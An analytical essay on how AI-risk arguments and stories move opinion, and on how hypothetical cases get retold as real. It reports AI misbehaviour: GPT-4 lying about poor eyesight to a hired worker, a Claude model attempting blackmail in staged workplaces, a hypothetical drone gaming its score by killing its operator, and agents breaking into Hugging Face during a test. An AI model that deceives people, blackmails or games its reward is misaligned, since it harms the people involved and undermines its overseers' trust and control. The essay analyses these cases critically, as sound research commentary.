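Campaigners often assume that a nearer date will worry people more. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 using job loss, a danger milder than extinction and easier to picture. They showed some of their 2,440 American adults a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. The text had no characters and little argument.

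According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecasts together raised concern about unemployment. Shorter timelines generally did not raise it further, and no date changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent upheaval.

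That explanation is a guess, because Menon and Zhang did not measure how credible people found each date. The result was significant for 2060 but not for 2026, which does not establish that the two dates had different effects. They also questioned people only once, when a forecast for 2026 was easy to dismiss, and people might respond differently to the same text after two more years of rapid progress.

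Giving a date is a weaker way to make a danger feel near than the personalised stories Ashkinaze and colleagues used to increase psychological closeness. Menon and Zhang's result is still evidence against the idea that urgency alone wins support for policies.

### An evening at Harvard

The largest reported shift came from a live event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, had collected objections beforehand and raised them while questioning Soares for about 35 minutes. The audience then asked questions for another 13.

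*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers that audience members gave before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

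The jump in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven bands, and Kestin and Soares scored each answer at the middle of its band, so the median rose 20 points when it crossed from the 40–60% band into the 60–80% band. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The people who had heard least about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all.)

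| How much they had heard or read before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People at the "expert level" considered themselves expert in the arguments about AI risk, not in building AI systems. The two who lowered their estimates are far too few to establish a trend, and the fact that nobody raised theirs is also weak evidence. If experts raised their estimates as often as people who had read a great deal, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of ten would do so. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior reading only after the event, when somebody who had just found the arguments stale might have felt more like an expert.

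Selection is a larger problem. People who spend an evening hearing the case that AI will kill everyone are unusual, and 93% of this audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate before the event was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development. Half of the audience is missing from the matched results, including 40 people who answered before the event but not after it. Some of them may have left early because they were unpersuaded.

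Soares also has a stake in the result. He gave the talk, co-wrote the book and the paper, and heads MIRI, which campaigns on the same message. Kestin and Soares disclose these roles and acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk, though the polling was anonymous. No comparison group answered the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture, so readers cannot separate the talk's effect from the effects of pressure or of being asked twice.

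Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise in the audience's estimates. The ratio compares the 29 rises and 6 falls with the assumption that the two were equally likely, so it is evidence that estimates tended to rise, but not that AI is dangerous or that the new estimates were better than the old ones. They treat rising confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but a newcomer can feel surer after an hour with a skilled speaker without being better informed about the probability. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject.

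The survey cannot separate the effects of the argument, the speaker, the objections and the audience's interest in the subject, and the event did not test a story. The outcome does fit a reader's suggestion to Grace that each counterargument should come with a reply. Kestin's objections did not reverse the audience's views as the written ones had in the AI Impacts poll, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

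### Four readings for AI researchers

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how reading material affects the views of people who work with AI. Field emailed 1,090 of them, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, and roughly one in eleven worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each then received one of four readings at random and rated the statements again.

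One reading was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*, explains why advanced AI might not do what people want. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning mostly about technologies other than AI. Field chose a passage from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for its vivid and emotional picture of the near future. The baseline was a *WIRED* news article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction.

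Participants were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. They judged Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. Some complained sharply about the texts, with one seeing "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and another objecting that the writer had extrapolated naively from a graph, a criticism similar to the one titotal made of *AI 2027*.

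*Situational Awareness* is closer to a forecast than to a story, since it argues from trends in computing power. Field therefore compared different kinds of essay, and the survey does not show how experts respond to an invented case with characters and a plot.

The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of a story on attitudes in Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis. If Aschenbrenner's passage had moved experts as much as an ordinary persuasive story moves the public, Field would probably have missed the effect. The 10% response rate adds doubt about whom the answers represent, and Field did not contact people again later.

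### Why experts might not move

Experts may have already considered the arguments, in which case hearing them again would give them little reason to change their estimates. This would explain why the shift in the Harvard table declines steadily from 12 points among near-beginners to 3 among the well-read. But if the arguments had once moved well-read people as much as they moved the newcomers, the well-read should have arrived with higher estimates. Estimates before the event were similar at every level of familiarity. Perhaps the well-read had met the objections along with the arguments, or perhaps the effect of a talk wears off. Newcomers who choose to attend such an event may also already be unusually worried.

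Prior reading is a weaker explanation for Field's experts, because many of them had done little of it. Instrumental convergence, which is central to many arguments about AI takeover, is the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and their own survival. Of Field's participants, 63% had at most heard of the term, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Some may have known the ideas without the names. About half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation, which is part of instrumental convergence.

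The rival explanation is that experts are defending a settled worldview. Field found that answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself and wanted more caution. Field sees the similar responses to four very different texts as evidence of these worldviews, and adds that people "may both be defensive and find it challenging updating their beliefs."

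Similar responses could equally come from a small sample or from texts that gave readers little reason to change their minds. A cluster of beliefs does not prove defensiveness either, since someone who thinks AI is only a tool could reasonably conclude that people can switch it off and that the warnings are exaggerated. The participant who objected to the graph gave a reason that a neutral judge might accept.

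Field also suggests that scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature, which fits poorly with the idea of a worldview that resists argument. If ignorance caused the scepticism, a good text should have reduced it. The readings were short excerpts, which may be why they did not. The link between knowledge and concern is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about safety.

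AI researchers as a group do change their views when the evidence changes. Their median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Field says the release of ChatGPT had a large effect on how they saw progress. If they were simply defending a worldview, they would have explained ChatGPT away. But expertise does not protect people from being swayed by a plausible plot. The forecasters in Istanbul broke the conjunction rule by judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone.

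Prior reading therefore seems the simpler explanation for the ten self-described experts at Harvard, if there was anything to explain. A settled view of what AI is fits Field's sceptics better, provided that such a view can still be open to evidence. The gap between experts and everyone else may also be smaller than it looks, because most people, expert or not, do not revise their view of the world's future after a few minutes' reading. Two-thirds of the ordinary Americans in the AI Impacts poll did not change their estimate either, and the average barely moved.

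### The comparison nobody has made

None of these researchers gave people the same content both as a story and as an argument. A fair comparison could start from one chain of events, such as an AI agent copying itself out of a company's computers and evading deletion. Writers would turn it into a scene with characters and a plain argument, both with the same steps, facts and stated uncertainties. A third group would read something unrelated, to show how much people's answers change just because they are asked twice.

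All participants would give probabilities before reading the story, straight afterwards and a month later. The researchers would ask how likely the story's exact chain of events is, and how likely any loss of control over an AI agent is. Rating the exact chain as more likely than the wider event would break the conjunction rule, and the story might make that mistake more common. At least one question should be about something that will be settled within a year, so that the researchers could score the answers.

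Because the facts would be identical, any extra change in belief among the story's readers would come from the story form. The follow-up would show whether that extra change faded, or grew as it seemed to among Appel and Richter's readers of *The Kidnapping*.

The same design could distinguish between the two explanations of expert resistance. Researchers would give AI experts one familiar argument and one new piece of evidence, such as an unpublished test result. Experts who had already weighed the familiar argument would respond only to the new evidence, while experts defending a worldview would find reasons to reject both.

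Such a study would need many more people than Field's. Detecting a modest difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people in each group, or 1,200 for three groups. At a 10% response rate, 12,000 AI researchers would have to be contacted. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 in 2023, so adding the experiment to a survey of that size may be the cheapest option. Members of the public would be easier to recruit, and Wilson paid only $125.71 for 80 online participants.

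## How hypothetical events come to be reported as real

A fair comparison between a story and an argument assumes that readers know which one they are reading, but outside an experiment they often don't. An invented case can come to be presented as true without anyone meaning to deceive, because the people who pass it on usually don't know it was invented. This happened to an Air Force officer's story about a drone, a security company's example involving toothbrushes and a medical journal's descriptions of patients.

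### The drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), a long summary of the event by two of the society's editors, includes three paragraphs on his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

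They reported a "simulated test" in which an AI-enabled drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator approved or forbade each attack. The drone killed the operator for getting in its way. When the trainers deducted points for this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it. Their report quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation" and "We trained the system". Nothing in the quotations suggests that the test was hypothetical, so Hamilton probably didn't say so in the talk. The next paragraph of the report describes another American officer, who writes openly fictional stories about future operations to help decision-makers.

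The summary went up on 26 May and attracted little notice until 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of it, according to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI*. Many posts left out that the killing had supposedly happened in a simulation. News sites reported the story on 1 June. Channel 4 collected the headlines, including one from Insider about a drone that "tried to attack its human operator" during an American military simulation.

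Vice quickly corrected *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, which ends with a log of the changes. At 8:37 on the evening of 1 June, the editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that nobody had died. At 12:55 the next morning, they added the Air Force's denial that it had run any such simulation. At 7:30 they added Hamilton's admission that he "misspoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

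The official explanations did not quite agree. An Air Force spokesperson, quoted in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), said the remarks had been "taken out of context", which puts the blame on the people who repeated them. Hamilton blamed his own wording, which fits the quotations better. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact could not establish who had devised the thought experiment. It also could not inspect every simulation the Air Force had run, but the only source for this one had withdrawn the claim.

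### Did anyone need to run the experiment?

Hamilton added that the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and did not need to in order to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He was right that a badly designed scoring system would reward the drone for attacking its operator. Suppose it finds ten missile sites, earns 10 points for each one it destroys, and is forbidden to attack three of them. The table shows its score under different rules, assuming that the drone may fire when it hears nothing. (The numbers are made up.)

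| Scoring rule | Obey the operator | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for any site | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points only for sites the operator approved | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rules reproduce Hamilton's story, including the switch to the tower, and the third removes the incentive. The assumption about what the drone does when it hears nothing from its operator matters just as much. In Hamilton's account, the human gives the final go-ahead. If the drone's weapons stay locked until someone approves a strike, it cannot fire when the operator is dead or the link is broken. Joseph Trevithick raised a similar objection in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, asking whether the system could rewrite its own limits.

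Experts disagreed about how plausible the story was. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn*, Paul Scharre, who had criticised the plot of *Slaughterbots*, said that software trained with points often exploits its instructions. One program learned to pause a game of *Tetris* before the last brick fell so that it could never lose. But Scharre said that such surprises rarely involve software understanding its controller's role and turning on them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, did not think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them. In the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, the aerospace engineer Steve Wright said that designers add a second, conventionally programmed computer to cut off the first if it misbehaves.

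An experiment could have settled some of this by showing whether the software ever found the trick, how often, and under which rules. It could also have come out the other way. The inventor of a thought experiment chooses the ending, so the story is almost no evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1) unless the reasoning is new. Here it was not new, since, as Vice pointed out, Nick Bostrom had in 2003 described a machine that removes anyone who interferes with its goal of making paperclips. Once Hamilton withdrew the claim that a simulation had taken place, readers should have returned almost to their earlier view, with a small allowance for the judgement of a man whose job was testing AI.

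The thought experiment was still useful for deciding what to test. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, was glad that people like Hamilton worried about such scenarios, which she said were the reason for testing in simulation. Her reasoning is a good argument for running the experiment that Hamilton thought unnecessary.

### Three million toothbrushes

On 30 January 2024 the *Aargauer Zeitung*, a Swiss newspaper, reported that criminals had infected about three million internet-connected toothbrushes and used them to flood a Swiss company's website with traffic. According to the article, the attack took the site down for four hours and cost millions. The newspaper's source was the Swiss office of Fortinet, an American security company. The reporter acknowledged that the example sounded like a Hollywood film but said it had really happened.

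English-language technology sites repeated the story in early February, and security researchers soon doubted it. Nobody had named the victim, and no network operator had reported the attack. Most smart toothbrushes connect to a phone by Bluetooth and have no internet connection of their own.

On 7 February Fortinet told reporters that its staff had mentioned toothbrushes in an interview to illustrate a type of attack. It said the example did not come from its research and that translation had blurred the line between hypothetical and real events. The newspaper's publisher rejected this. It said Fortinet's Swiss representatives had presented the attack as real in a meeting about current threats, had given the length of the outage and the scale of the damage, and had withheld the victim's name to protect a customer. The publisher also said it had sent Fortinet the article before publication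 and nobody had objected to the claim that the attack had happened.

Translation cannot be the whole explanation, because the German original already reported the attack as real. The newspaper's account is more specific than Fortinet's, but both had reputations to protect and neither published a recording of the meeting. Fortinet may not have said in the meeting that the attack was hypothetical, or the reporter may have missed it. If the newspaper did send the text for checking, Fortinet had a chance to correct this before the article was translated.

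The details the newspaper cites in its defence are weak evidence that the attack happened. An invented attack can have a duration and a cost, and a company can refuse to name its customer whether it is disguising a real case or inventing one. Readers also have to trust Verizon that its disguised break-ins are based on real cases.

Fortinet's staff also didn't need an invented attack to show the damage that hacked household devices can do. In 2016 criminals used malicious software called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders. One of the resulting attacks made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach for much of a day. Investigators documented Mirai thoroughly.

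### Baby Boy Blue and 137 other articles

Doctors reading a peer-reviewed journal have more reason than news readers to assume that the patients described exist. From 2000, *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society, ran short articles tied to a national programme that monitors rare childhood conditions. They usually opened with a patient and went on to real statistics and advice. According to Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published*, none of the articles stated that the patients were fictional.

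In a 2010 article, Gideon Koren and Michael Rieder described "Baby Boy Blue", a drowsy infant with slow, shallow breathing whose mother was breastfeeding while taking codeine, a painkiller that the body partly converts to morphine. Koren had argued in *The Lancet* in 2006 that another baby had died of morphine poisoning through breast milk. David Juurlink, a Toronto drug-safety specialist, spent more than a decade disputing that explanation, and Baby Boy Blue was the one published case that made him doubt his view. In January 2026, The New Yorker's *Did a Celebrated Researcher Obscure a Baby’s Poisoning?* reported that when Juurlink asked about the case in a shared taxi, Rieder answered, "Oh, we made it up". *The Lancet* attached an expression of concern to the 2006 report within days.

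On 23 February the journal added notes to all 138 articles in the series, stating that every patient described in them was fictional. The Canadian Paediatric Society apologised in a statement of 6 March, *Separating fact from fiction* (2026). It said that programme staff had asked contributors for fictionalised cases but that everyone who oversaw the articles had failed to tell readers.

The journal's guidance did not always tell contributors to write fictional cases. Joan Robinson, the editor-in-chief, said the journal had chosen fictional cases at the outset to protect patients' confidentiality. But *Journal admits case reports published for 25 years are fiction*, in Medical Brief, reports that the guidance for 2010, the year of the Baby Boy Blue case, did not mention fiction. Guidance dated 2015 asked for "a fictional case", while a version archived in September 2025 asked only for "a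 short clinical example".

Robinson also argued that, apart from Baby Boy Blue, almost all the cases concerned well-known conditions, such as congenital syphilis, where a single report "would not generate any interest or ever be cited". Robinson was wrong about the citations. Retraction Watch found that other publications had cited 61 of the 138 articles, 218 times in all. The point about well-known conditions is a better defence. Doctors learn nothing false about syphilis from an invented baby with a typical case, because thousands of real babies have had it. But Baby Boy Blue appeared to be an independent observation of something that experts disputed, so inventing the patient amounted to inventing evidence.

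The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’: Pediatric journal’s fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies* found at least 117 citations of the 138 articles in peer-reviewed publications, and at least 2,194 citations of those publications. Most of the papers in the headline figure therefore never cited an invented patient directly. A paper may also have cited one of the 138 articles for its genuine statistics. The bureau's count shows how far an error could have spread, but nobody has counted how many of the 2,194 papers repeat one.

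Juurlink says that fear of codeine in breast milk led many mothers to give their babies formula instead. The *Lancet* report caused much of that fear, so the Baby Boy Blue article was only partly responsible. Juurlink wants the journal to retract the Baby Boy Blue article, because the journal added a note that the baby is invented but did not correct the discredited explanation.

The blanket notes also introduced an error. Farah Abdulsatar, a paediatrician in London, Ontario, had written about a real patient and cited the earlier publication of the case, but her article now carries the same notice as the rest. She told Retraction Watch that the editor had admitted the oversight but said that correcting the correction "would be difficult". Labelling each case accurately would have been easy while its author still remembered where it came from.

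### Staged tests retold as spontaneous behaviour

Staged tests of AI are harder to describe accurately than thought experiments because they are partly real. The model did produce the output, but researchers created the circumstances and often some of the steps.

In 2023 researchers at the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could get past a website's check for robots. When a human worker it was messaging jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on American television in the autumn of 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes him as saying that GPT-4 failed the check, went to a website where people hire workers, and duped one of them. Harari told the story again on *The Daily Show*, where the audience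 gasped, and in *The New York Times*.

Harari did mention that it was a test, but he credited GPT-4 with the whole plan. The researchers' published record shows that they steered it towards hiring somebody and carried out actions for it, since it could not use a browser by itself. Other retellings left out even more. *AI Valley*, a book by the journalist Gary Rivlin, calls the episode perhaps the most frightening result of OpenAI's tests but gives it only a few lines, as the newsletter essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* complains. GPT-4 did write the lie about its eyesight itself, and its written reasoning included the decision to make up an excuse.

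In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers gave great weight to single episodes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied videos of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of its signs copied what its teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argued that work on scheming likewise relied too heavily on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and clear hypotheses, and described software in terms of human motives.

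If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, researchers who run a test 1,000 times have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing the misbehavior at least once. If they publish only that transcript, readers cannot tell whether the model misbehaves 0.1% or 90% of the time.

One transcript is enough, however, to show that something is possible, and safety researchers often want to know only whether a model can deceive people at all. Some of them had also gone beyond anecdotes by the time the critique appeared. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic repeatedly tested 16 models in invented workplaces, varying the circumstances to see which ones led to harmful behaviour. Its researchers reported that they knew of no such case in real use. They also found that one Claude model attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which its written reasoning treated the situation as real, but in 6.5%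 of those in which it treated the situation as a test. This is the kind of controlled comparison Summerfield and colleagues wanted, though it does not show how often the model would meet such a situation outside a laboratory.

Popular retellings tend to omit these conditions. Drew Spartz, for example, put "murder" in the title of a video about an Anthropic experiment. Real events can now also be mistaken for hypothetical ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, but the company and its computers were real, so dismissing the intrusion as "only a test" is as bad an error as presenting an invented workplace as a real one.

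### Where the label goes missing

The four episodes differ in who knew the truth and how long it took to reach the public.

| Story | Who could have supplied the label | Where the label was | Time to a public correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Hamilton | Nowhere in the published summary | 7 days |
| Toothbrushes | Fortinet's Swiss staff | Disputed | 8 days |
| Baby Boy Blue | Koren, Rieder and the editors | At most in guidance for authors, in some years | More than 15 years |
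| GPT-4 and the worker | The researchers | In their published record | None needed at the source, but retellings continued |

**The label and the story were in different places.** Doctors read the patient's history, not the journal's guidance for authors, and television viewers don't look up test records. A separate label is also left behind when somebody copies the story. According to Gizmodo's *Medical Journal Admits 138 of Its Case Reports Were Entirely Made Up*, the copies of the paediatric articles in PubMed Central, a free American archive, carried no notice either.

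The more often a hypothetical story is retold, the more likely it is to lose the label that marks it as hypothetical. Suppose each person who passes the story on has an 80% chance of keeping the label. The chance that the label survives five retellings is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even with a 95% chance each time, it would survive ten retellings only about 60% of the time. People who receive the story without the label usually can't restore it, because they don't know it was there.

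**The speakers' work made them credible.** Hamilton ran AI testing, so when he said "we trained the system", listeners took it as a report of his work. Fortinet investigates attacks, and Koren and Rieder treated children. Such experience is a good reason to believe a speaker, so a thought experiment from someone who has it needs a clearer label than one from a novelist. In Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, the journalist admitted that he would have reported the drone story just as other outlets did.

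Hamilton described the drone killing as part of a simulation. Several headlines kept that qualifier, but many social media posts dropped it. The simulation had never taken place, but Hamilton had not said so, so headline writers could not have included this from his account alone. Reporters could have found out by asking the Air Force before publishing. Insider's reporters did ask, and the denial they received led other outlets to change their stories.

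The Royal Aeronautical Society corrected its summary of the drone story on 2 June, after others had already repeated it. An Instagram video posted that day told the story as fact, and Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim false three days later. The War Zone put its correction near the top of its article but left the original opening, which still reports the test as real. A reader's saved copy of Robinson and Bridgewater's summary has no correction. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that retractions had come unusually fast in this case but that "the damage was done". He did not quantify the damage, and nobody seems to have surveyed how many people heard the story without the correction.

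## Whether labelling a story as fiction changes its effect

Labelling a story as fiction could weaken its influence on opinions, prevent false beliefs, and protect the storyteller's reputation. Experiments suggest that it does some of these better than others. If Hamilton had called his drone story a thought experiment in his talk, and every headline had repeated the description, nobody would have reported a test that never took place, but people might still have been just as worried about armed drones.

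### Opinions shift with or without the label

Green, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, gave 392 students a speech that clashed with their views. They told some students that it came from a real event and others that it came from a drama. The speech had a version with strong arguments and a version with weak ones, because a critical reader should find the strong version more convincing.

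Students who enjoy hard thinking read the speech critically whether it was labelled as fact or fiction. Other students were more critical when they thought it was real, but when the researchers made the topic matter to them personally, everyone read critically. Overall, the speech was no more persuasive when labelled as fact than when labelled as fiction. A fiction label may therefore make some readers less critical, which would help an advocate whose arguments are weak.

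The speech had no plot, so it cannot show how people respond to a labelled story. Appel and Maleckar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, tested one on 186 members of a British online panel. They presented an account of a girl's murder at a shopping mall, which Green and Brock had also used, as non-fiction, fiction or a fake story. A control group read an unrelated story. Everyone then rated statements about how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

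| What people read | Readers | Average belief that patients are dangerous (1 to 7) | Rise over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 | – |
| Murder story as non-fiction | 36 | 4.79 | 0.89 |
| Murder story as fiction | 40 | 4.94 | 1.04 |
| Murder story as a fake | 40 | 4.46 | 0.56 |

The fiction label did not reduce the story's effect. Even readers of the "fake" version, who were warned that the story was a lie, changed their views more than half as much as readers who thought it was true, and the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. The fake label made a clear difference only to people who enjoy thinking things through. Among readers of the fake version, those who scored one standard deviation higher on that trait rated patients 0.33 points less dangerous. The fake version was also less absorbing than the other two, which seemed to explain much of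 why it persuaded people less than the fiction did.

With about 40 people in each group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two labels only if that difference was about 0.64 standard deviations or larger, so it could have missed a moderate one. It also used only one, unusually gripping story. But Green and Brock had earlier presented the same murder as a dream, and that did not weaken the story's effect either.

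One reason for these results may be that readers were not relying on the story being true. A single real murder shows only that a psychiatric patient can kill, which most people already knew, and is almost no evidence about patients in general. Readers who believed the story therefore had little more reason to change their views than readers who thought it was invented. A label should matter more for a claim that something is possible, such as that a cloned voice can fool a parent, because a single case would prove it, but only if the case were real. These experiments did not test claims of that kind.

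In a later experiment, reported in *Narratives' Impacts on Attitudes* (Frazer, Robinson and Knobloch-Westerwick, 2021), 171 American students read four 600-word stories that implied a position on immigration, abortion, healthcare or the death penalty. The stories appeared either on a news site or in an online book of short fiction. Half the students also saw a sign that the writer wanted to persuade them, such as the words "opinion editorial" in large red capitals.

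On a scale from −50 to 50, students moved an average of 6.2 points towards the stories' positions. Among the 116 who returned two days later, the average shift had fallen from 5.6 points to 3.6. Neither the format (news or fiction) nor the warning about persuasion changed the size of the shift or how much students mentally argued against the stories. A statistical test ruled out a medium-sized difference between news and fiction, but not a small one.

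However, the fiction label may not have fully registered. When Frazer and colleagues asked whether the events had really happened, students who read the fiction versions answered near the middle of the scale on average. They were more doubtful than the news readers, but many apparently weren't sure. The stories were modelled on real news reports, and readers who recognise a familiar kind of event may assume something like it did happen.

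Most experiments have found no difference in persuasion between stories presented as fact and stories presented as fiction. However, *Amazing but true*, which reports three studies, suggests that readers rely more on factual stories when they update their beliefs about the world. A fiction label therefore probably reduces a story's influence a little at most, and an advocate cannot count on it to prevent alarm.

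### Saying that AI wrote it

A notice that AI wrote a text identifies the author but, unlike a fiction label, doesn't tell readers whether the events happened, since AI can write an accurate account of a real break-in. The experiments on these notices are still useful because they are larger and test whether people discount a message when they have a reason to distrust its source.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support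 rose 0.11 points more among those who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label, a difference well within chance. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the effect by as much as 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of it.

Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed it. Only older participants reacted noticeably worse to the AI label than to the human one. But the messages were factual arguments, which readers can assess without knowing who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expected a larger penalty for AI messages that sounded more human.

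In three experiments reported in *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024), people who thought ChatGPT had written a story were less absorbed in it, argued back more and agreed less with its message. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that this reaction appeared whether the real author was a program or a person. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no similar penalty in enjoyment or originality when 254 people each rated one of two 200-word pieces of fiction, but it did not measure persuasion.

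Part of a personal story's force may come from readers' belief that somebody lived through it, whereas an argument's force does not depend on who makes it. If so, an AI label should weaken a first-person account of a ransom call more than a policy brief about ransom calls. But a fiction label also tells readers that nobody lived through the events, and it did not weaken the murder story. Readers may instead dislike AI writing, in which case Chu and Liu's result would not carry over to invented cases written by people.

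### Whether warned readers still learn false things

Appel and Richter's readers picked up false claims, such as that exercise weakens the heart, from a story they knew was fiction. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tested a more specific warning. They gave students short stories containing factual errors and later a general knowledge test. Warning students that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. Rewriting the stories for 12-year-olds, so that readers would have more attention for noticing errors, did not help either.

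Making students press a key whenever they spotted an error did help, but they still picked up some false answers. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments for a blog on the psychology of fiction, students repeated about 5% of the errors they had caught. A single notice at the start of a thriller about voice cloning would therefore probably not stop viewers from absorbing its mistakes about banks or phones. They would need reminders where the mistakes occur, which few film-makers would accept.

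Warnings have more effect when the question is whether a particular event took place. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a 60-second video in which a fictional official, John Carter, seems to admit in a bar to taking a bribe. In one version an actor plays Carter, and in another software replaces his face with a different actor's. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowns out the confession. Viewers rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely yes).

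| Video and warning | Carter is guilty | Video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out, no warning | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, warning that this video is one | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real video, warning that deepfakes exist | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real video, false warning that it is a deepfake | 1.29 | 0.97 |

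The specific warning reduced the deepfake's effect on judgments of guilt by about 63% compared with the control. The confession still influenced viewers who said they believed the warning. Psychologists have found the same pattern with false news and call it the continued influence effect.

The warning that deepfakes exist lowered ratings of guilt almost as much, without making viewers any surer that the video was fake. It seems to have made them more cautious in general, and the caution extended to the real confession. Blanket notices, like those on the 138 paediatric articles, one of which describes a real patient as fictional, can likewise make people doubt documented cases.

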